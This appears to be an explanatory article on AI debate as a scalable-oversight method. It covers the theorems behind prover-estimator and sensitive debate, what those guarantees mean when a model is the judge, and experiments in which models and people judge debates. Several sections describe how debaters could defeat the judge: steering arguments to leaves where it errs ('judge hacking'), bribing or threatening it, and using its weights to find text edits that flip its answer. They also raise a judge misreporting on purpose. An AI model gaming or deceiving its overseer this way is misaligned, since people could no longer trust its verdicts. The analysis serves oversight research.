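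The correction therefore means that errors can no longer shrink as they pass from subclaims to the claim they support, and they usually grow. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that explains the original version, described a stable argument as one where 90% belief in each subclaim should lead to, say, 95% belief in the main claim. Under the corrected definition, Bob can put the remaining 10% on all the evidence failing together, which leaves the main claim no more certain than its subclaims.

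The second condition is provability. A way of splitting a problem is provable by the debaters if a single strategy available to the prover answers the original question and every subclaim correctly. Irving explained in the comments on the post that stability alone is not enough, because one could rewrite a problem in algebraic form so that it always had plenty of independent evidence, but the prover might be unable to evaluate any of it.

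### Why the last round weighs most

With ρ = 4, Bob can lie about the main claim and spread the lie over the subclaims, so that his error on any one of them is a quarter as large. Another split reduces it to a sixteenth. If every round carried the same weight, he would gain more from the original lie than he would lose when the oracle exposed the small error that remained.

The corrected protocol therefore multiplies the rewards by ρ in each round, which exactly offsets the decrease in the error. The table shows what an honest Alice earns in a debate with two splits when her claim is true. In the last two columns, Bob starts by giving the claim zero probability.

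| Stage | Weight | Bob is honest | Bob lies until the end | Bob lies, then gives true probabilities after the first split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 1/64 | 1/64 | 0 | 0 |
| First split | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Second split | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle's answer | 1 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Total | | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

In the fourth column, Bob's estimate for the final claim is 15/16. The oracle returns "true", and Alice gains the remaining 1/16 at full weight. Bob loses four times as much by lying as he would have by being honest, whichever round he is caught in.

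Alice loses this protection if her argument is less stable than the protocol assumes. For example, if the weights are those in the table but each split produces ten subclaims that must all be true, Bob can reduce his error to a tenth at each split, and Alice ends up with 1/100. Bob then benefits from lying, because 1/100 is less than 1/64.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 6.1 uses these calculations to guarantee completeness and soundness, both stated in terms of the prover's payoff. Completeness holds on questions where the argument is ρ-stable and the debaters can prove it. An honest Alice can then secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with *d* splits, even if Bob has unlimited computing power.

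Soundness limits what Alice can earn if she is sometimes wrong. For every strategy she might use, there is an estimator that holds her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if Bob does more computation. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. The paper therefore describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. An honest prover with only a delicate argument may go unrewarded, but a dishonest one can't profit from it.

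With ρ = 4 and two splits, an Alice who is always right can earn 1/64, or about 0.016. If she is wrong on a fifth of the questions, she earns at most about 0.0125 plus η. Training has to detect this difference of 0.003. The oracle's answer can change a single payoff by as much as 1, so errors at the leaves could easily hide the difference. With the twenty halvings that a million-step computation needs, the whole margin is about one in two million.

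Theorem 6.2 gives the consequence for training in terms of a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can. If stability and provability hold on nearly all questions, then in every such approximate equilibrium Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, which is 95% when ε is 1%. In the proof, the 5ε is the sum of 2ε for questions where stability or provability fails, ε for the estimator's imperfection, and 2ε for the players being only approximately at equilibrium.

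Both soundness and the equilibrium result hold on average over the training questions. The payoff from a single prover-estimator debate is only loosely correlated with the truth, whereas each verdict in doubly-efficient debate is correct with a known probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the payoffs lead the debaters towards correct answers but don't let the judge tell who is right on every question.

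### What the judge has to supply

The oracle in these theorems is a fixed function that gives one yes-or-no answer to each leaf question, and this answer is correct by definition. None of them is a counterpart to the 2023 theorem about random oracles. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving treats people as random oracles but relies on the underlying computation, rather than the debate protocol, to handle their mistakes. The computation might, for instance, ask enough people the same question for the noise to average out.

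The verifier also needs a trusted source of random numbers to draw answers from Bob's probabilities. Ordinary code can provide this and compare the draw with Bob's earlier estimate.

The rule for combining subclaims is harder to supply. The theorems assume that it gives the correct answer to a claim whenever the answers to the subclaims are correct. For a computation split into two halves, this is a matter of logic. For the drug studies, somebody has to decide that a majority would settle the question. If the eight favourable studies all used the same patients, for example, counting them as eight pieces of evidence might be a mistake, and correct leaf answers would not fix it. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge given three pieces of evidence could tell whether they are independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may not work for loosely defined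 tasks because it has no good way to aggregate correlated evidence.

This assumption is stronger than any that doubly-efficient debate requires, because there the instructions are fixed in advance. In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses the subclaims, so every split the rule accepts has to lead to the same answer.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, described how this could fail. Suppose people tend to find claims improbable when their tone is negative and probable when it is positive. Alice can then word the subclaims so that people's answers contradict each other. If Bob predicts these answers accurately, his probabilities are inconsistent and he loses in an earlier round. If he keeps his probabilities consistent, he disagrees with the judge in the last round. Irving replied that such a bias could make the underlying computation unsafe before any debate began, and called it a big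 issue.

### What the debaters have to supply

The judge in these theorems doesn't need to understand the whole argument or notice that a flaw is hidden in it. That work falls to the estimator, who has to produce probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth. The proof allows him a number of elementary operations that grows in proportion to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split and *n* is the length of the question. Any of these operations may call on Alice's own strategy.

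Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this effort as comparable to Alice's, but that is true only if *q* is small and fixed. With twelve subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) is about 69 billion. Theorem 6.2 also sets η to ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, which multiplies the bound by another 41 million when ε is 1%, ρ is 4 and there are two splits. These are worst-case upper limits, and a practical estimator may need far less effort.

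The proof constructs the estimator by starting with equal probabilities for all possible answers and correcting them whenever Alice's strategy distinguishes them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which take too much computation to find, so nobody can run this procedure. The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists but gives no practical way to find one. For actual training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best response.

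Bob also needs access to the same knowledge as Alice. When another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving answered that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, which in practice means they are the same model or similar ones. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she would probably find arguments that Bob couldn't counter. The theorems therefore require closely related debaters, but they don't specify whether the judge may be related to them too.

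*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) was the first attempt to train language models with this protocol. The prover and the estimator both started as the same one-billion-parameter Llama model and debated questions about long reading passages. Two larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the leaf oracle, using a majority vote over several checks. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and the prover barely changed during training. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

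Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. But in their transcripts, the small models often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, which suggests a simpler cause. Guan and Hou also found that the oracle's feedback was noisy and only weakly correlated with correctness. Because the experiment combined weak debaters with an unreliable judge, we can't tell which of the two prevented learning, and we learn little about how the protocol would work with stronger models.

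Barnes, who had described the original problem, was impressed by the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved her examples. She wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated always achieves soundness, but it also throws out honest arguments that depend on many steps.

### A guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a random check and covers the same class of stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is more sensitive than ρ allows, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The debate continues on that subclaim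 in the same way until the oracle checks a leaf.

In the drug example, Bob would pick one of the eight favourable studies at random. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least two of them are wrong, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. But if she claimed that exactly 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and Bob could object that the argument was too sensitive. He doesn't need to know anything about the studies in either case.

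An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, and an Alice whose answer is false loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Both guarantees hold for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 splits, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer, and about 4,700 debates would catch it with 99% probability. One loss is enough to reject Alice's answer, so an honest Alice needs the judge to be right at the end of all 4,700.

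The judge must still give correct leaf answers, and people must be able to verify the rule for combining subclaims. Li and colleagues allow the rule to reject a split that may be valid but is hard to verify, in which case the debater who proposed it loses.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgment and observe the answers. When ρ is at least 4 at each of five splits and the leaf questions are all different, Bob and the judge together need about 1,000 queries to be right 99% of the time. To use fewer, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how the judge arrives at its answers.

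## What do the theorems still prove when the judge is a model?

The proofs in the debate papers never rely on the oracle being human, although the papers describe it as human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define an oracle as any function that takes a question of a given length and returns yes or no. A frozen model that always gives the same answer to the same text is such a function. The 2018 theorem also allows the judge to be any polynomial-time algorithm. The theorems therefore remain true when a model replaces people, but the replacement changes which answer counts as correct.

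### From people's answers to the model's answers

Let H be people's answers to the oracle queries and J a model judge's answers. M is still the set of instructions the debaters carry out. M(*x*; H) is the result for a question *x* when people answer every query, and M(*x*; J) is the result when the model does.

When people are the oracle in the transcript protocol, the honest side defends M(*x*; H) and always wins. If a model replaces them, the side that defends M(*x*; J) always wins, and the proof doesn't show how M(*x*; J) relates to M(*x*; H).

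Suppose the debate is about a contract with 1,000 clauses, and the instructions are to approve it only if every clause is fair. Lawyers would object to one clause, which renews the contract automatically, but the model judge rates such clauses as fair. So M(*x*; H) is "reject" and M(*x*; J) is "approve". When B points to the renewal clause, the verifier asks the model about it, the model rates it as fair, and A wins. The theorem's guarantee holds because the protocol's result matches M(*x*; J), even though lawyers would reject the contract.

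The theorems cover the step from the debate to M(*x*; J). They do not establish whether M(*x*; J) agrees with M(*x*; H), or whether M(*x*; H) is true. None of the papers states the result this way, but it follows from their definitions.

The *K*-Lipschitz condition in the theorem about random oracles comes closest to bounding the difference between the two results, because it compares two oracles. Suppose *K* is 2 and the model's probability of saying yes is always within three percentage points of people's. The probability of the final result then differs by less than six points, so the side that defends people's answer would still win at least 54% of debates, instead of 60%.

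However, the condition uses the largest difference on any single question. If 95% of lawyers call the renewal clause unfair and the model always calls it fair, that difference is 0.95. With *K* = 2, the bound on the final result is 1.9, which rules nothing out because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The bound would still be 1.9 if the model agreed with people on every other question.

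### What the model itself must satisfy

The theorems hold for any oracle that meets their conditions, so a model judge has to meet them itself. Some conditions are easier for a model to meet than for people. The theorem about random oracles requires that repeated answers to a question are independent and that the probability of a yes stays the same. A frozen model that samples its answers from an unchanged prompt meets both requirements by design, whereas people get tired, learn and talk to each other. The theorem also needs 20 million or more answers to a single question, which a developer could get from a small model but not from human raters.

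The recursive protocols are more demanding because every accepted way of splitting a claim has to lead to the same answer. Suppose a model judge labels 9 as prime when asked directly, but correctly judges that 3 divides 9. Then 9 counts as prime if the debaters put the whole claim to the judge, but as composite if Alice first splits the claim into "2 does not divide 9" and "3 does not divide 9". Whoever chooses the split therefore decides the outcome. Since the judge's answers don't define a single correct answer, the theorems about prover-estimator debate and sensitive debate don't apply.

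Charlie Steiner's objection about positive and negative wording raised this problem for human judges. For a model, "the same question" means identical text, so each rewording is a new question that may get a different answer. Even swapping the order of two arguments often changed the small Gemma judge's preference.

### Independence, honesty and limited capability

Debaters can easily predict a judge that comes from the same model, but the proofs already allow for this. In the definition of soundness, the dishonest debater has unlimited computing time and can ask the oracle any question before each move, so it can know every answer the judge would give. If that debater cannot win, neither can one that predicts the judge only because they share a model.

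The honest debater also has to predict the oracle's answers, which should be easier if the judge is an exact copy of the debaters than if it is a person.

Shared lineage does harm when the honest side shares the judge's mistakes. Suppose the model judge wrongly classifies the renewal clause as fair, so training rewards that answer. If B correctly predicts what lawyers think, it objects at first, loses, and learns to stop objecting. Until then, a person reviewing disputed clauses could discover the error. If B makes the same mistake as the judge, it never objects, so the clause is never among the disputed ones that a person would review.

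The problem continues after training, when B's objections are the only check on A's output. An error that A and B share passes this check.

The proofs do not assume that the judge is honest. Only the debaters receive payoffs, and the oracle is part of the rule that determines them. If a model judge misreports on purpose, its false answers become part of J, and the theorem guarantees that the side that predicts them wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study, points out that debaters might try to bribe or threaten the judge. A threat would work if the judge believed it, even if the debaters could not carry it out. Unlike a polynomial-time formula, which has no beliefs, a language model that reads the debaters' words might react to a threat.

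The theorem for a fixed oracle still applies to a judge that misreports, provided its answers depend only on the question. A judge that remembers earlier debates or favours a debater it recognises may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The theorem then no longer applies, because the judge is not a fixed function of the question.

The proofs also limit how much work the judge needs to do without requiring that it be unable to do more. If a model judge could solve the whole problem alone, the theorems would still be true, but the debate would be unnecessary.

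The proofs require the judge to stay the same, as a frozen judge does. If a developer updates it while the debaters train, M(*x*; J) can change. A more capable judge is still useful in practice because it usually makes fewer mistakes on leaf questions, but the theorems don't measure that benefit.

### Random errors and fixed errors

Majority voting removes a model judge's random errors but not its fixed ones. If the judge is right 60% of the time on a question, with independent errors, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. A judge that makes the same error every time gets all 101 answers wrong.

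A judge's answers to the same question can also vary but be wrong more often than right. If the judge is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 answers is right only about 2% of the time, so voting makes the judge less accurate on that question.

Testing a judge once on each question doesn't distinguish these cases. The table compares four imaginary judges that all score 90% on such a test.

| Judge | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of a majority of 101 |
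|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every question | 90% | almost 100% |
| Always right on three quarters of questions, right 60% of the time on the rest | 90% | 99.5% |
| Always right on nine tenths of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% |
| Always right on five sixths of questions, right 40% of the time on the rest | 90% | 84% |

Carro and colleagues found little benefit from voting when the judges were copies of one model. They instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or a mistaken belief about a topic, then had panels of copies vote after a debate. Panels of three were right 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When most of a panel held the same mistaken belief, voting did not correct it. Because the researchers planted these beliefs, the result doesn't show how often copies of a model share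 errors in ordinary use.

### Leading a debate to an error

Even very rare fixed errors can matter, because the debaters influence which leaf question reaches the judge. The following figures are a new calculation based on the debate about primes.

There are 82,025 primes up to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A model judge with fixed errors on 0.01% of the numbers in this range would be wrong about roughly 105 of them. A developer who tested it on 1,000 random numbers would have about a 90% chance of finding no error. Bob picks a half in each of the twenty rounds, so he can lead the debate to any number he likes. If the debate ended on a random number instead, it would reach an error only about once in 10,000 debates.

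Suppose the judge mistakes 60 composite numbers for primes and 45 primes for composites. If Alice gives the true count, Bob can steer the debate to one of these 105 numbers, where the judge contradicts her and she loses. The only count she can defend against every reply is the judge's own, 82,040. By the theorem, debaters who play optimally in front of this judge settle on that count. Once both do, neither disputes the judge's errors, so the debates stop revealing them.

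The same errors don't affect the answer if the question is whether fewer than one in ten of the numbers are prime. The true share is about 7.8%, and 105 errors hardly change it. If Alice states only true counts, Bob can still lead her to a number that the judge gets wrong. But if she states the judge's counts, she wins and still defends the right conclusion. Training would then produce a correct answer with some false details.

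Rare errors are most dangerous when a debater chooses what the judge sees. In the extended version of doubly-efficient debate, debater A proposes its own solution and then justifies it. Suppose A can write 2²⁰ versions of a contract, all of which lawyers would reject, and the judge approves 0.01% of them. A needs to find only one of those roughly 105 versions. Under the theorem, the answer to "is there an acceptable contract?" is then yes, even though lawyers would have rejected every version.

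*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes the same difficulty for human judges. Irving considers the assumption that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions. Even if that holds for the questions people normally meet, it doesn't make the debate safe, because trained debaters could concentrate on "some alien distribution of questions", most of which people get wrong.

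Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, frames the argument in terms of human psychology. In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), he presented an analysis in which debaters exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering their arguments towards the judge's cognitive blind spots. Carro and colleagues say that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. The three researchers consider it crucial that judges be reliable in the worst case, across all the claims an adversary can reach, not only on average.

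Their argument is compatible with the theorems, which define honesty differently. A debater who exploits an error in J is dishonest by people's standards but is defending the correct answer by the theorem's. The damage depends on whether the error affects the conclusion and whether real debaters find it. Debaters have a strong incentive to look for such errors. Kenton and colleagues say that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task.

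### How much error the margin allows

In prover-estimator debate with *d* splits, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the largest amount she can win or lose on the judge's final answer. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 1/256, or about 0.39%.

Alice can lose the whole of that larger amount if the judge makes an error. Suppose the final claim is true and Bob correctly gives it a probability of 1. In the strategy that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use for their proof, an honest Alice always declares the estimate for a true claim too low. She normally loses nothing by doing this when Bob's estimate is exact, but she loses 1 if the judge wrongly calls the claim false. If this happens on a share *e* of the final claims that the debates reach, her average payoff is 1/256 − *e*, so an error rate of 1/256 is enough to erase her margin.

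Alice could avoid this loss by declaring that Bob's estimate is about right. But an Alice who knows about the judge's error can do better by declaring the estimate too high, which earns her 1 when the judge calls the true claim false. If she can reach such a leaf in more than one debate in 256, this earns her more than an honest Alice earns against an honest Bob. Alice picks the subclaim in each round, so she has considerable control over how often she reaches one.

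Bob can stop her by learning to predict the judge's errors. His probabilities then describe what the judge will answer instead of what people would. The theorem's guarantee holds again, but it applies to M(*x*; J).

The table shows how quickly the margin shrinks. Each entry is the error rate that reduces an honest prover's guaranteed payoff to zero under the strategy in the proof.

| | 1 split | 3 splits | 5 splits |
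|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 2 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| ρ = 4 | 6.3% | 0.39% | 0.024% |

Training could tolerate error rates no higher than these. The difference between a prover who is always right and one who is wrong on a fifth of the questions is even smaller, about 0.0008 with ρ = 4 and three splits, so an error rate below 0.1% could hide it.

Confirming that a judge is accurate enough would take considerable human effort. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1/256, people would have to check about 770 leaf answers and find no mistakes. For five splits with ρ = 4, they would have to check about 12,000. The sample would also have to come from the leaves that trained debaters reach, and it would go out of date as the debaters kept training.

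Sensitive debate, the later protocol by Li and colleagues, has no payoff margin of this kind, but it is also vulnerable to judge errors. With ρ = 4 and five splits, an honest Alice has to win about 4,700 debates in a row. Suppose Bob picks subclaims at random as the protocol prescribes, and the judge is wrong on 0.01% of the leaves he reaches. The chance of at least one wrong judgment in 4,700 debates is then about 38%. A dishonest Bob can ignore the prescribed probabilities and go straight to a leaf where the judge is wrong.

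A few errors by the judge threaten completeness in this protocol more than soundness, because a single error does not fully protect a lie. In the example of the twelve drug studies, if Alice falsely claims that eight are favourable, she must be wrong about at least two of the eight. If the judge is mistaken about only one of those two, Bob's random choice still has a one in eight chance of exposing the lie, instead of one in four. The risk to Alice disappears only if the judge is wrong about both.

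### A judge with known weights

A developer can let the debaters query a model judge without limit, or give them its weights. In the example with an error rate of 0.01%, a debater that tried random questions would need about 10,000 attempts on average to find an error, provided it could recognise one. No developer could afford to give debaters this much practice on human raters. With the weights, a debater can also calculate which edits to a text would change the judge's answer, and so find errors faster than by guessing.

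This access doesn't contradict any assumption, because the theorems already give the debaters the oracle. It makes real debaters more likely to behave like the ideal ones in the proof. That is an advantage when J and H agree, but when they disagree it moves the debaters toward the judge's answer and away from people's.

A judge with known weights is also no longer a black box, which removes some of the reasons for holding a debate. Doubly-efficient debate was designed to reduce how many questions a human has to answer. If a model answers them instead, the developer can often run the instructions in full. For example, a review of a thousand studies on caffeine needs about a thousand calls to the model. This produces M(*x*; J) directly, without debaters or the risk that training fails to reach the optimal strategies. A debate may still save computing time, and it still gives the debaters a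 training signal. The recursive protocols remain more useful than doubly-efficient debate because their trees of subclaims can be too large for anyone to write out.

A second debater may also be unnecessary in principle. Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem need only one prover. They fail when the judge is a black box, but they apply to a model with known weights because it is code. One prover could then convince a verifier that M(*x*; J) is yes. For a language model with billions of weights, this would take a lot of computation, since the proof would have to cover the arithmetic of every call to the judge.

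Sampling can also take less computation. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest reading a debater's uncertainty from its token probabilities, which a language model calculates for each possible next word or part of a word. If the judge answers with a single "yes" or "no", a developer can read the probability of that answer in the same way. One run of the model then replaces the 20 million samples that the theorem about random oracles would need. This doesn't work directly if the judge writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the probability then depends on all the reasoning it might have written.

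Li and colleagues' lower bound on the number of queries also applies only to black boxes, so a protocol that used the judge's weights might need fewer queries to find M(*x*; J), but it would not bring J closer to H.

### Human judges have fixed errors too

All of these arguments about errors also apply to people, so using a model judge replaces one set of fixed errors with another. Voudouris's analysis is about human judges, and Irving writes that both the UK AI Security Institute's work on debate and Anthropic's research agenda treat systematic human error as a weak point of the method. If most lawyers misunderstood a type of clause, human judges in debates would approve or reject contracts based on that misunderstanding.

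The new set may even be smaller. Carro and colleagues found that, before any debate, model judges without planted beliefs chose the correct statement about 80% of the time, compared with about 48% for people. The statements were about scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, and the models' training data probably included the facts. On questions like these, M(*x*; J) could be closer to the truth than M(*x*; H).

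But people don't all make the same errors. If a verifier picks a rater at random each time, one rater's fixed error becomes random error across the group. For example, if 40% of people have a misconception, a majority of 101 randomly chosen people will be right about 98% of the time. If 60% have it, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. If a model has the misconception, all its copies have it too. Voudouris proposes a related remedy, debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate, but he warns that it helps only when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

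A model's disagreement with people is also easier to measure than people's own errors. A commenter asked Irving how anyone could verify the error rate ε when there is often no better source than human judgment. Irving answered that in some cases one could spend more resources, for instance on teams of experts who take more time. To check a model against people, a developer can take leaf questions from debates between the trained debaters, ask people the same questions, and compare the answers. This estimates the disagreement between J and H, which the theorems leave open, but it doesn't reveal errors that the model and people share.

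Irving also suggests letting Bob overrule a small share of the oracle's answers, so that Alice can win only with an argument that survives that many errors. This would work the same way with a model judge. It still depends on knowing how many errors occur on the questions the debaters choose, and Irving describes any such figure as an assumption.

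## Do model judges reach better verdicts after a debate, as people do?

In most experiments on this question, the judge reads a debate transcript in ordinary prose and says which side is right. The theorems cover more complex protocols, in which the judge only has to answer a leaf question.

Suppose two models debate whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor in England, ever sustained a fusion reaction. In a typical experiment, the judge reads several hundred words of argument and weighs them as a whole. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge might only have to say whether a particular report gives the reactor's output as 59 megajoules. A judge that can't follow a long argument could still answer that correctly. But a judge that weighs long arguments well may make the same errors on leaf questions every time, and its score on transcripts would not reveal them.

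The debaters in these experiments are also ordinary models instructed to argue. Nobody has trained them to the point where neither can improve its chances of winning, so the results don't measure completeness or soundness. Guan and Hou used a protocol with proven guarantees, with models answering the leaf questions, but their debaters barely learned. The other experiments measure whether a judge decides better after reading the arguments, which matters for any version of debate.

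### Hidden information in earlier experiments

Two studies from 2024 found different results for model judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had strong models debate questions about a long passage that the judge could not read. Debate helped both people and weaker model judges reach better verdicts, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone.

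Hidden information probably explains much of the difference. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence from a hidden passage gives the judge a fact it had no other way to learn. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from debaters supplying evidence rather than the judge checking arguments better. The theorems concern a judge who has too little time or computing power to work through the whole problem, so tasks with nothing hidden match their setting more closely.

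The second study also found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. A judge that is the same model already knows what the debaters know, so its accuracy may drop because the transcript adds little except a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

### People gained, but most models did not

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested people and models as judges of the same debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments such as nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and exascale computing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges picked a statement and rated their confidence both before and after reading the debate.

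The study had 507 human participants across five conditions. In the main debate condition, 92 people each read one debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. For comparison, another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned statement, a setup researchers call consultancy. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

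The 92 people started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it, so their result alone is weak evidence. But another 232 people read a debate and gave individual verdicts before a group discussion. Combining the published figures for all 324 people gives a rise in accuracy from 48.5% to 58.6%.

The next table compares the 92 people with eight models that received no instructions about what to believe.

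| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | no |
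| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Gemma's fall depends heavily on the order of the arguments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 42.4% with the same change in order. These two judges largely favored whichever argument came first, and their accuracy averaged over both orders was not far from chance. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect, at least in the runs where the researchers gave it a belief.

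The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, and Carro and colleagues suggest this left them little room to improve. On this view, debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, as it did for people, and less when it has to change a judge's mind.

Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 85.3% to 79.0% doesn't show that it handled the arguments worse than people did, because it started with far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Of the 324 people, 167 first chose the wrong statement, and 58 of them switched to the right one. Of the 157 who were right at first, 25 switched to the wrong one. A judge that started at 85.3% and changed its mind at the same rates would end at about 77%. The comparison is rough, since many of the people were guessing at first, and someone who knows an answer should be harder to talk out of it.

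GPT-5.2 did better than people by this measure. It corrected 13 of its 30 mistakes and gave up only 2 of its 168 right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of 16 mistakes but gave up 11 of 180 right answers, so its overall score barely moved. Gemma's starting accuracy explains very little of its result, because a judge that started at the same accuracy and responded to the debate as people did would have stayed above 70%.

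Even after losing accuracy, every model except Gemma ended up more accurate than the people. If a developer only wanted accurate labels for these 100 pairs of statements, most of the models would be better judges than the people, and several would do best without a debate. But scalable oversight is meant for questions the judge can't already answer, and a high score on familiar facts is little evidence of how well a model would judge those questions.

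### Judges with a planted belief

Carro and colleagues also ran the debates with planted beliefs, so that the models started from a lower level. Half of the judges received a true belief and half a false one, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. When given a false belief, most models chose the wrong specific statement before the debate, as did most people with the same misconception.

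The debates helped people with a false belief more than they helped most of these models. Among 45 such people, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-4o's from 17.7% to 26.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. When the researchers planted a true belief in GPT-5.2 instead, its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5%, so debate strengthened the planted belief in both cases.

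These results are harder to interpret than the ones without planted beliefs. The model had to answer from the assigned perspective, but it also had to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model might see these instructions as conflicting. A model that kept the false belief may have been playing its assigned role well, whereas the people really held their false beliefs. The results are therefore better evidence of how models handle an assigned role than of how they would correct their own mistakes.

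Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that no domain experts checked the statements, that the questions needed specialist facts rather than long reasoning, and that the debater was only slightly more capable than some of the judges. Debate might work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, which would fit the earlier results on much weaker judges and identical models. The researchers call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the capability gap directly. But people also benefited from debate, although the researchers presume they were the furthest behind the debater.

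### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Prior knowledge matters less when the judge can see the whole problem but often can't solve it. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to infer a rule from example grids. One of their judges, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%.

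One model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. A second model, the critic, wrote whether it agreed and why, and the judge then labelled the answer correct or incorrect. In the consultancy comparison, the judge read only the proposer's defence. Neither model had to argue for something it considered false, so the proposer's case was not artificially weak.

The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most answers are correct. The table shows how many points debate added over consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself when its verdict was right.

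| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

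Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones. This matters for training because a judge that approves a wrong answer rewards the model for bad reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. For gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smallest Qwen judge it was less than one point better. Both judges also checked less after receiving a critique.

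Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether the failure of just one would prevent a gain. A judge might stop checking because it is weak, or it might have little to gain from a critic that knows no more than it does. With only five pairings, the explanation is a plausible hypothesis, as the researchers say.

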